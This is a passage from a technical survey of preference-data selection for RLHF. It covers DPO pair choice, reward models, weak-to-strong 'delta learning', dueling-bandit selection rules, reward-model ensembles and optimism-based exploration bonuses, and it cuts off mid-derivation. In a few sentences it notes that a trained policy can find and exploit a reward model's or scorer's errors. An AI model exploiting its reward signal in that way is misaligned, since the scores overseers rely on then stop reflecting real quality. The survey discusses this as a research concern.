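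Reward models may also rarely fail badly among the responses they score highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses to each prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure of the top scores alone at predicting where choosing the top-scoring response would backfire. However, these tests used fixed sets of responses, and a policy trained against a reward model can find errors that such sets do not contain.

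### What carries over from weak pairs

The example with three responses exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it treats their rewards as unrelated to those of any other response. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all of them. Shen and colleagues consider a model whose reward is a weighted sum of features, such as clarity or accuracy. If $\phi_{i,1}$ and $\phi_{i,2}$ are the features of the two responses in pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the chance that the first wins, the labels' total information about the weights is

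$$\mathcal I=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})^{\top}.$$

A comparison is therefore useful only if its outcome is uncertain and the two responses differ in their features. Comparing two weak explanations that differ in clarity shows how much weight raters give to clarity, and that weight also helps to rank excellent explanations.

This is why training can get started. When Chen and colleagues ran ordinary iterative DPO, the first round used only pairs of responses from the starting model, yet the updated model outscored the starting model on 78% of the AlpacaEval prompts.

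If no weak response contains an apt analogy, that feature is zero in every pair, so the labels carry no information about its weight, no matter how many the developers collect.

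## Does training on higher-reward responses give a better model?

Training on higher-reward responses usually gives a better model when those responses are the preferred ones, but pairs of weak responses can also improve a stronger model. Researchers test this directly by collecting responses from any convenient source, scoring them with a reward model or a language model, and training the same policy on pairs with different scores. Nearly all of these experiments use DPO.

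Three properties of a pair of responses are easy to confuse. The absolute reward is how highly one scorer rates the pair's responses compared with other responses to similar prompts. The margin is the difference in reward between the preferred response and the rejected one. The distance from the policy is how unlikely the model being trained is to write such responses. Replacing an ordinary preferred response with an excellent one often changes all three.

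### The preferred response matters more than the rejected one

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open fine-tuned model not yet trained on preferences. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. They trained one policy for each combination below. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's response to a GPT-4 baseline's, with a correction for length, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

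| Preferred response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 12.7% | 76.8% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 79.3% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 78.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 79.5% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 80.4% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 80.8% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 79.0% |

Improving the preferred response raised the win rate by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by at most 2.9 points. Neither change had much effect on maths accuracy.

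In the first half of the table, a better preferred response also means a wider margin over the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. In two comparisons, they raised the average score of the preferred responses by 2.2 and 3.0 while keeping the margin roughly constant, and the win rate rose by 8.7 and 7.1 points, respectively. When they instead widened the margin by 1.6 and 3.2 using identical preferred responses, the win rate rose by only 1.4 and 0.8 points.

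He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, got a similar result from the same starting model. They collected responses from 17 open models, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score each one from 0 to 9, and trained on 30,000 pairs at a time. With the same distribution of margins, training on pairs whose preferred response scored 8 or 9 beat training on pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points, averaged over six benchmarks. The gain was 9.22 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.1 on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The pattern held when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did the scoring.

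The starting model's own responses scored 6.69 on average, so the low group mostly taught the model to prefer responses worse than its own. The groups were matched on margin but apparently not on prompts, so some of the low scores may come from prompts that no model could answer well.

### Why DPO depends on the preferred responses

Pan and colleagues explain their result by working out which policy minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the preferred responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones, and suppose the two responses in a pair are independent draws. If a pair contains $y_1$ and $y_2$, the odds that $y_1$ is the preferred one are

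$$\frac{\pi_w(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_l(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_w(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_l(y_1\mid x)}.$$

The loss is smallest when the policy's implied reward difference equals the logarithm of these odds. The implied reward of a response is therefore $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, up to a constant, and the best policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

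The rejected responses can matter less when the preferred responses are nearly all excellent. In that case, $\pi_w$ is close to zero for both clumsy answers and false ones, so both get a ratio near zero, whichever of them the developers use as rejected responses.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the preferred responses limit how good the model can become. This is exactly true if $\beta=1$ and the rejected responces come from the reference policy, because the formula then reduces to $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\pi_w$ and training only copies the preferred responses. With a smaller $\beta$, the same formula can give a policy that is much better than the preferred responses. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the excellent one makes up 1% of the reference policy's responses, 1% of the rejected ones and 2% of the preferred ones. The best policy writes the excellent response 2% of the time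 with $\beta=1$, but 92% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. A small but consistent difference between the preferred and rejected responses is therefore enough for a large improvement, provided the excellent response appears in the data.

DPO behaves like imitation in one setting, where the preferred responses are fixed and the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. The rejected responses then have almost no effect on average when β is small. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of its own samples in proportion to how often it generates them cancels out. Training is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues confirmed this on UltraFeedback, where online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% and supervised fine-tuning reached 35.8%.

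### The worst response is a poor choice of rejected response

The usual recipe draws five responses per prompt, then uses the one with the highest reward as the preferred response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response. Drawing more samples can raise the reward of the preferred response, but Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that it eventually gives a worse model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

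To find out why, they drew 200 responses per prompt from each of four models and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean reward and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Training on all 21 possible pairings gave 84 policies. With a suitable rejected response, results improved as the reward of the preferred response rose. The best rejected response was usually the one two standard deviations below the mean, not the worst. A follow-up with 400 samples and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a win rate of about 24% before training, gave these win rates:

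| Rejected response | Preferred: highest reward | Preferred: 2 standard deviations above mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 standard deviation below mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 standard deviation above mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 standard deviations above mean | 28.4% | – |

The exact position of the rejected response seems less important than avoiding the two extremes. When the highest-reward response was preferred, rejecting a response anywhere from the mean reward to two standard deviations below the mean gave nearly the same result. Xiao and colleagues' practical recipe is consistent with this. It prefers the best of up to 200 samples and rejects the worst of five, which is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean if rewards are normally distributed. Win rates rose with the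 number of samples for all four models, except for a slight drop for one model between 100 and 200 samples.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of the worst response to saturation. The gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ rewards grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where σ here is the standard deviation, and the logarithm of the sigmoid is flat for large gaps. However, the DPO loss uses the policy's implied rewards, which start out equal regardless of the reward model's scores. Saturation can therefore explain the failure only indirectly. The policy may quickly learn to tell extreme pairs apart, perhaps from an obvious defect in the worst response, and then learn little more from them. The training loss supports this explanation, since it was lowest for the pairs of best and worst responses even though the resulting policy was not the best.

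He et al. also found that an intermediate margin worked best. On their ten-point scale, margins of 2 or 3 beat margins of 1 by 1.29 points on average and margins of 4 or more by 5.42 points.

Pairs of two very good responses did badly in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, although such comparisons are the most useful for learning how excellent responses rank. A reward model had already ranked every response in that experiment, so DPO only had to transfer the ranking to the policy. In iterative RLHF, the ranking is still unknown and has to be learned from raters' labels, so a pair that is a poor training example for DPO can still be useful to label.

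### Weak pairs can improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) presents the main evidence that high-reward responses are not always necessary. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could already write better ones.

Their clearest demonstration uses the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. After supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. It wrote 1.1 when the preference was reversed, and 6.1 when both responses in each pair had three headings. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it never appears in the data, but that can hold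 only if training on one response doesn't affect others. In a real network, the same parameters determine the probability of every response, so training the model to prefer three headings to two can also make responses with 80 more likely.

This also worked for general response quality. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues used, to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, without a judge checking which were better. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which draws on much larger models and uses GPT-4o as a judge, raised it to 63.0. Training the model to prefer the 1.5B model's responses to a 0.5B model's raised the average to 59.3, even though the 1.5B model itself averaged 45.8.

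A proof for a simple classifier shows how this is possible. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends on the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between that vector and the correct one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' unit vectors. That difference has a component $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$ in the correct direction, where $\alpha_c$ belongs to the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ to the worse, so it helps even if both teachers are poor. The student, with cosine $\alpha_0$, begins to improve if

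$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0 N,$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. With many dimensions, $N$ is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs work once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

The factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ makes the same pair less useful to a better student. If the student's accuracy is 95% instead of 80%, the left side is about 14 times smaller. In this simple model, weak pairs can start the improvement but contribute less as the policy gets better.

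### How both results can hold

Geng and colleagues compared all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The benefit of a better preferred response levelled off once the model that wrote it was about as good as the one in training. The benefit of a wider margin levelled off at about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. The first finding agrees with part of He and colleagues' result, since most of their low-scoring preferred responses were below the starting model's level.

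The choice of benchmark explains more. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, Qwen 2.5 3B was no better than the 8B model on average, but it scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (17.8 against 12.2), so the preferred responses were not weak in chat. Training on them raised the 8B model's score to 36.1, compared with just 15.8 when the preferred responses came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scored only 7.2 itself. Better preferred responses therefore also went with much better results in this experiment on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark where Pan and colleagues found their large effect.

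A margin also has to reflect quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that when one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, the label can be guessed from their styles. If a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the preferred responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, guessing from that feature alone gives an accuracy of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|p_c-p_r|$. With headings in 90% of one model's responses and 30% of the other's, that is 80%. In the paper's experiments, the original dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which mixes responses from many models and uses a language model as judge, raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.14 on average. Using more models helped somewhat even without the judge. The drop with fixed pairs of models conflicts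 with Geng and colleagues' success on two starting models, so the method seems to depend on which models supply the pairs and which one is trained on them.

Distance from the policy explains some of the failures. When Geng and colleagues paired responses from the 72B model with responses from the 32B or 14B model, training made the 8B model worse, even though both responses in each pair were excellent. Both also became less likely during training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the DPO loss depends only on the relative margin between the two responses, so the loss can fall while both become less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

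Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, came closer to isolating the effect of distance. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems, keeping the correct preferred responses fixed and varying the rejected ones, all of which failed at least one test. Rejected responses from smaller models worked better than the trained model's own mistakes in all 18 combinations they tried. For a 14B model, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when they replaced its own mistakes with those of a 1B model. Among one small model's mistakes, those that the 14B model was less likely to write gave 63.1% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for the more likely ones. Near misses share much of their content with correct answers, so training a model to avoid them may also make it less likely to write the useful parts.

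He et al. found a larger effect in the same direction. They compared three ways of pairing the starting model's responses with other models' responses, and averaged the scores over three benchmarks. The average was 29.4 when either kind of response could be the preferred one, 23.4 when the starting model's responses were always preferred, and 15.9 when they were always rejected, which is slightly below the 16.9 before training. But Pan et al. raised their win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% by mixing in 10% of pairs whose rejected response came from the starting model. A small share of such pairs may therefore help, even if training only on such pairs does harm.

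So in iterative RLHF, a method that finds higher-reward responses may also change how far those responses are from the policy. If the resulting model improves, the higher reward may not be the only reason.

### Rewards from imperfect scorers, and a single round

All these results depend on the source of the rewards. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to check the labels in five public preference datasets, and its scores matched only 70–80% of the labels in four of them, including UltraFeedback. A scorer's accuracy on a standard test is not a reliable guide either. He and colleagues got results 1.4 points better with scores from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than with scores from a dedicated reward model, although the reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench and Llama 84.0. Xiao and colleagues found that their recipe also worked with a second reward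 model. But AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as judge, and if the judge and the scorer both rate the same style highly, selecting for that style will look like an improvement.

Most of these studies also fix their data before training, and none follows the effect of better responses through several rounds of new comparisons. Training on a better preferred response in one round makes similar responses more likely in the next, so the gain could grow over successive rounds. It could also shrink if the policy's responses become less varied or if the policy learns to exploit the scorer.

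## How should the pair to compare be chosen from several candidates?

Developers in iterative RLHF must choose which two responses to show the rater before anyone has judged them, unlike in the experiments on DPO pairs. If the policy generates 20 answers to a prompt, there are 190 possible pairs, and the budget may cover only one label. A selection rule uses the labels from earlier rounds to choose the pair. Most of these rules come from research on dueling bandits.

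### The dueling bandit

In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines, pulls one arm at a time and sees how much it pays. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and sees only which one won. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) proposed this setting for search engines, because users' behaviour shows which of two sets of results they prefer. *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) studied a fixed list of $K$ options. Yue and colleagues also mention the taste of food, which has no natural scale but is easy to compare.

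The learner has to choose both options together because neither gives a reward signal on its own. How much a label reveals depends on the pair.

Regret also depends on both choices. If $a^*$ is the best option and the learner compares $a_t$ with $a'_t$ in round $t$, the regret for that round is

$$R_t=P(a^*\succ a_t)+P(a^*\succ a'_t)-1.$$

Suppose the best option beats a rival 88% of the time. Comparing the two incurs a regret of $0.50+0.88-1=0.38$. Comparing the best option with itself incurs no regret, but the learner can do so safely only after making enough comparisons that do incur regret to identify the best option.

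A widely used solution is double Thompson sampling, which Wu and Liu introduced in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016). *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021) sets out the steps:

1. The algorithm keeps a table of how often each option has beaten each other option.
2. It works out an optimistic estimate of every win probability, and sets aside the options that would beat too few rivals even on those estimates.
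3. It draws a plausible win probability for every pair at random, and takes the remaining option that beats the most rivals in this draw.
4. It makes a fresh draw of the probabilities against that option, and uses them to choose the opponent.

If two options have rarely been compared, the range of plausible win probabilities is wide, so the option that looks worse sometimes comes out ahead and is compared again. More data narrows the range, and the algorithm stops choosing poor options. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), the algorithm's total regret over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $K^2\log T$.

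### From options to responses

A table of wins doesn't work for a language model, because the options are all the texts it could write, and every new prompt brings a new set. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat RLHF as a contextual dueling bandit, in which the learner sees a context before it chooses. The prompt is the context, the responses are the options, and the rater picks the winner. A reward model replaces the table, so a label on one pair also changes the estimates for similar responses to other prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, researchers usually measure regret in rewards instead, as $r(x,y^*)-\tfrac12\big(r(x,y)+r(x,y')\big)$, where $y^*$ is the best response.

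Liu and colleagues point out that regret is the right measure only in some applications. When ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better, the user has to read both, so both should be good. A paid rater can read a bad answer without harm, so the developers care only about how good the final model is and how many labels it took.

### Which pair each rule picks

Suppose the policy has written four explanations of why the sky is blue. The developers have used earlier labels to estimate the reward of each, with a standard deviation that measures their uncertainty. The range in the table extends one standard deviation above and below the estimate.

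| Candidate | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a clear textbook explanation | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B: an explanation built on an unusual analogy | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| C: a rhyming poem | −1.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 to 0.5 |
| D: one vague sentence | −2.0 | 0.3 | −2.3 to −1.7 |

**Best against worst** pairs the candidates with the highest and lowest estimates, A and D. By these estimates, A wins 98% of the time, so the reward model learns almost nothing new from the label. The pair may still be useful for training the policy with DPO.

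**Double Thompson sampling** draws a plausible reward for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest. It then redraws the rewards until a different candidate has the highest, and compares the two. If the rewards follow independent normal distributions, A has the highest reward in 67% of draws, B in 31% and C in 2%, so the method compares A with B about 93% of the time. It almost never picks D, which has practically no chance of being the best.

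**Upper confidence bounds** replace the random draws with optimistic estimates. The simplest version compares the two candidates with the highest upper limits, B (2.5) and A (2.2). MaxMinLCB, a more cautious method, first picks the response whose worst-case chance of beating any rival is highest, which is A. It then picks the opponent against which A's worst-case chance is lowest, which is again B.

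**Choosing the pair with the largest uncertainty about the outcome**, often called infomax, ignores how good the responses are. The chance that C beats D could be anywhere from 31% to 94%, depending on where their true rewards lie within the ranges, while the chance that A beats B could be from 33% to 85%. Infomax therefore compares C and D, the poem and the vague sentence, although neither is likely to be a good answer.

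Zhao and Jun make a different objection to rules based only on the width of the uncertainty. The reward difference between A and C could be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.7, but A is better throughout that range. The difference between A and B has a narrower range, from −0.7 to 1.7, but either response could be better. Zhao and Jun therefore divide each pair's uncertainty by its estimated reward difference, and choose labels that reduce the largest of these ratios. In the example, A and B have the largest ratio. However, they aim to predict the winner of every pair, including pairs of poor responses, so their method would also use labels to compare C and D.

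### Estimating uncertainty with an ensemble

An ordinary reward model outputs one number and doesn't indicate how reliable it is. The usual remedy is an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. Training many large networks would take a lot of compute, so researchers keep one language model frozen and train several small networks, called heads, on top of it. The frozen model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and each head turns that list into a reward. The average of these rewards is the estimate, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty. To make a draw for Thompson sampling, one can pick a head at random.

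The heads should agree where the labels settle the matter and disagree elsewhere. To keep them from converging everywhere, training penalises each head for moving away from its own starting weights $\phi_k^0$. The loss for an ensemble of $M$ heads is typically

$$\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left[-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(r_{\phi_k}(x,y_w)-r_{\phi_k}(x,y_l)\big)+\lambda\,\|\phi_k-\phi_k^0\|^2\right],$$

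where $\phi_k$ are the weights of head $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, add a term that keeps the rewards centred on zero. Comparisons can't detect a constant, so two heads that agree on every comparison might otherwise differ by 5 on every response, and their disagreement would look like uncertainty.

Infomax looks for pairs on which the heads disagree, not pairs that every head considers close. If every head gives two responses an even chance of being preferred, the developers already know that the rater's choice is a coin toss, and another label would change little. If half the heads give the first response a 5% chance and the other half give it 95%, the average is also 50%, but one label will show which heads are probably wrong.

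### Choosing pairs for a fixed language model

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* that such rules can reduce the number of labels needed. They kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed and trained only a reward model on top of it, with an ensemble of ten heads for the rules that need uncertainty estimates. Each active rule chose two of 100 responses to a prompt, while passive sampling drew only two. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the rater, sampling winners according to the Bradley-Terry model. Two labels for the same pair agreed only 62% of the time on average, as one would expect if the better response won about three comparisons in four.

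To test each method, Dwaracherla and colleagues had its reward model choose the best of 100 new responses to each of 2,048 prompts, then compared that choice with a single response from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the result of 30,000 passive labels with about a tenth as many. This saves labels but not computing time, since the active rules needed 100 responses for every label and passive sampling needed only two. The advantage seemed to grow with the amount of data, which led them to speculate that the method could save several orders of magnitude more labels at larger scales. Google DeepMind returned to this question with a new system in 2026.

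The experiment also helps to separate the benefit of using uncertainty estimates from the benefit of preferring good responses. Boltzmann exploration samples responses with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\tau}$, where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\tau$ is a chosen temperature, so it favours good responses but ignores uncertainty. It performed best among the rules without an ensemble, but much worse than double Thompson sampling. On one prompt, the simulated rater preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 labels, the reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration still scored the second higher. The model trained with double Thompson sampling had also been wrong at times, but its range of plausible values always included the correct one, and it later scored the first higher.

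Infomax had the opposite weakness, doing very well at first and then falling far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that it kept collecting labels for responses that would never be chosen, like C and D in the example.

All the methods eventually stopped improving. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the small reward models, but the methods also can't do better than the best of 100 responses from a fixed language model.

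### Choosing pairs while the policy learns

Liu and colleagues removed that ceiling by training the policy on the selected pairs. In each step of their method, SEA (sample-efficient alignment), the current policy generates 20 responses to a prompt. The first response in the pair is the one that a randomly chosen head scores highest. The second is the one whose predicted chance of beating the first varies most across the 20 heads. In the example, if the first response is A, the second is B. A simulated rater labels the pair, and both the heads and the policy learn from the result.

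SEA also reduces the need for the rater's labels in a way unrelated to selection. After the first 1,000 samples, randomly chosen heads, instead of the rater, label about 30% of the policy's training pairs. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, selection alone improved on passive sampling, and adding the heads' labels improved the results further, so better pairs account for only part of the total saving.

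Liu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using at most 50,000 labels. With DPO, SEA matched the win rates of passive online training with between a fifth and a half as many labels, and its final win rate was higher. It also beat passive training with two other loss functions, although by less in the 1-billion-parameter tests. APL, an earlier method that selects pairs by the policy's own implied rewards instead of an ensemble, saved many labels at 1 billion parameters but almost none at 6.9 billion. Success with a small model is therefore weak evidence that a selection rule will work with a larger one.

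The simulated rater in these experiments always preferred the response with the higher reward, so it was more consistent than human raters. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, the results varied more, but SEA still performed best.

Liu and colleagues also compared three selection rules. Double Thompson sampling produced the best responses during training, which is what matters with live users, and infomax produced the worst. SEA's own rule produced the best final model, followed by infomax and then double Thompson sampling. They explain that double Thompson sampling tends to pick two similarly good responses, and comparing these provides less information and also makes DPO updates smaller.

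This reverses the order of infomax and double Thompson sampling that Dwaracherla and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the two studies used the labels differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues needed them only to identify the best of 100 responses, so close comparisons between the leading candidates were valuable. Liu and colleagues also trained on each pair with DPO, which benefits from a clear difference between the responses. SEA's candidates also came from an improving policy, so infomax may have wasted fewer labels on bad responses.

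### The best response and the best pair

Melikidze and colleagues carried out the most systematic comparison. They had 30 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, respond to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, a rule chose two of the 30 responses, and a large Qwen judge scored both from 1 to 5. After every 64 prompts, they trained an ensemble of 20 heads on the results. They used each completed dataset to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model.

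The researchers devised two of the rules themselves, and both aim for a large difference in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the response with the highest reward in one random draw with the response with the lowest reward in another. In the example, this gives A against D about half the time and mostly B against D or A against C otherwise. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow, which is B against C, since B could be as good as 2.5 and C as bad as −2.5. Both rules can select a response whose reward is uncertain even if its estimate is neither the highest nor the lowest.

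The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and RewardBench 2 tests the reward model.

| Rule | Judge's score, preferred | Judge's score, rejected | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
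| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Judge scores all 30, highest against lowest | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB were designed to find excellent responses, and they did. But they usually paired one excellent response with another, and training on these pairs produced a worse policy than training on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that selecting the best response is not the same as selecting the most informative pair. DRTS and DeltaUCB chose slightly worse preferred responses and much worse rejected ones. DPO produced a better model from just 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs than from 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the older bandit rules.

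Results with different pools of models support this explanation. DRTS raised the average by 11.2 points when it could choose from all 30 models, by 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest, and by 7.3 with the 15 smallest. With the 15 largest, the gain was only 1.7 points, because a pool of uniformly strong models left DRTS with few large differences to find.

The conclusion depends partly on using DPO. When Melikidze and colleagues trained on the full datasets with SimPO, a related method that doesn't use a reference policy, the gain was 16.6 points with random pairs and 18.1 with DRTS, a difference not much larger than the typical variation between training runs. Other researchers have found that active selection offers little or no advantage over random choice. Infomax data were also risky, since training on them with IPO, another alternative to DPO, reduced the model's accuracy on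 school maths problems from 75.8% to 0.1%.

The advantage for reward models is also less certain than the table suggests. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, the average on RewardBench 2 was 27.7 for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 for random pairs in the table. The average gains after DPO were still far above those for random pairs, at 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB. The main results used settings tuned separately for DPO and for reward modelling, which may explain some of the difference between them and the repeated runs.

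Comparisons between excellent responses may still be useful, especially with a more discerning rater. Double Thompson sampling's preferred and rejected responses differed by only 0.27 points on the judge's scale, so the judge may not have been able to tell which was better. The judge's scores agreed with UltraFeedback's original labels on 77% of pairs, and it probably did worse on pairs this close. The study collected all its data before training the policy, using responses from other models, so it doesn't show which rule works best over several rounds of iterative RLHF.

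### What selection cannot reach

All of these rules select from responses that a model has already written. An excellent answer that the policy writes once in a million attempts will almost certainly be missing from 100 samples, and a better reward model or uncertainty estimate doesn't change that.

Training the policy between rounds helps because it improves the next set of candidates. Liu and colleagues tested a version of their method that kept the policy fixed and, like Dwaracherla and colleagues, used the reward model only to pick the best of several samples. This version stopped improving once the reward model had learned what it could, while the versions that trained the policy improved further.

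Adding responses from other models, as Melikidze and colleagues did, also widens the range of candidates, but this works only while another model writes the kind of response that is missing. A developer whose own policy is the strongest available has to change what that policy writes.

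## How can an exploration bonus lead the model to new responses?

An exploration bonus changes the training objective so that, in the next round, the policy generates responses it would otherwise rarely produce. Most of these bonuses follow the principle of optimism, which is to act on the highest reward estimates consistent with the data. The response then either earns a high reward or gets a label from the rater that improves the next estimate. Optimism is therefore meant to correct the underestimates that plain sampling can leave in place for many rounds.

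The blue-sky example used upper confidence bounds to apply this principle to four explanations that the policy had already written, but an exploration bonus has to apply it to every response the policy could write.

### Why direct optimism is infeasible

In principle, developers could list every reward function that fits the labels about as well as the best one, find the best policy for each, and adopt the policy with the highest predicted value. But there are $10^{500}$ possible 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and a neural network has far too many possible parameter settings to list. Xie and colleagues note that earlier algorithms of this kind must solve constrained problems that are neither convex nor differentiable, which rules out ordinary gradient training.

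A reliable range around each estimated reward could also guide exploration. However, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that constructing such ranges is extremely difficult for large neural networks.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give an algorithm that calculates the uncertainty of a pair of responses in full. It searches for two reward functions that agree on all past pairs but disagree as much as possible on this one. With a bonus based on that disagreement, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They acknowledge that repeating this search in every round can be computationally demanding, and they propose a second algorithm that avoids it.

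### One extra term in the DPO loss

In May 2024, three groups independently published methods that need much less computation and add a single term to the DPO loss. They are VPO, from Cen and colleagues; XPO, from Xie and colleagues; and SELM, from *Self-Exploring Language Models* by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024).

VPO has the simplest derivation. It starts from an idea that control theorists proposed in 1982, which is to bias the reward estimate upwards instead of computing a range around it:

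$$\min_{r}\;\big\{\ell(r)-\alpha J^*(r)\big\},\qquad J^*(r)=\max_{\pi} J(r,\pi).$$

Here $\ell(r)$ is the usual loss on the comparisons, and $J(r,\pi)$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty. $J^*(r)$ is therefore the value the best policy would achieve if $r$ were the true reward, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. If two reward functions fit the labels equally well, this objective selects the one with the higher $J^*(r)$. If a reward function has a high $J^*(r)$ but conflicts with the labels, the increase in $\ell(r)$ can outweigh that advantage.

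$J^*(r)$ looks hard to compute, but the exact solution for the best policy $\pi_r$ makes it easy. For every response,

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log Z(x).$$

The average of the left side over the best policy's responses is $J^*(r)$. The right side doesn't depend on the response, so the left side has the same average over any other policy's responses.

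One obstacle remains. Adding 5 to every reward for a prompt raises $J^*(r)$ by 5 without changing the fit to the comparisons, so the objective has no minimum. Cen and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the responses of some fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ to have an average reward of zero. Averaging the equation over those responses then gives

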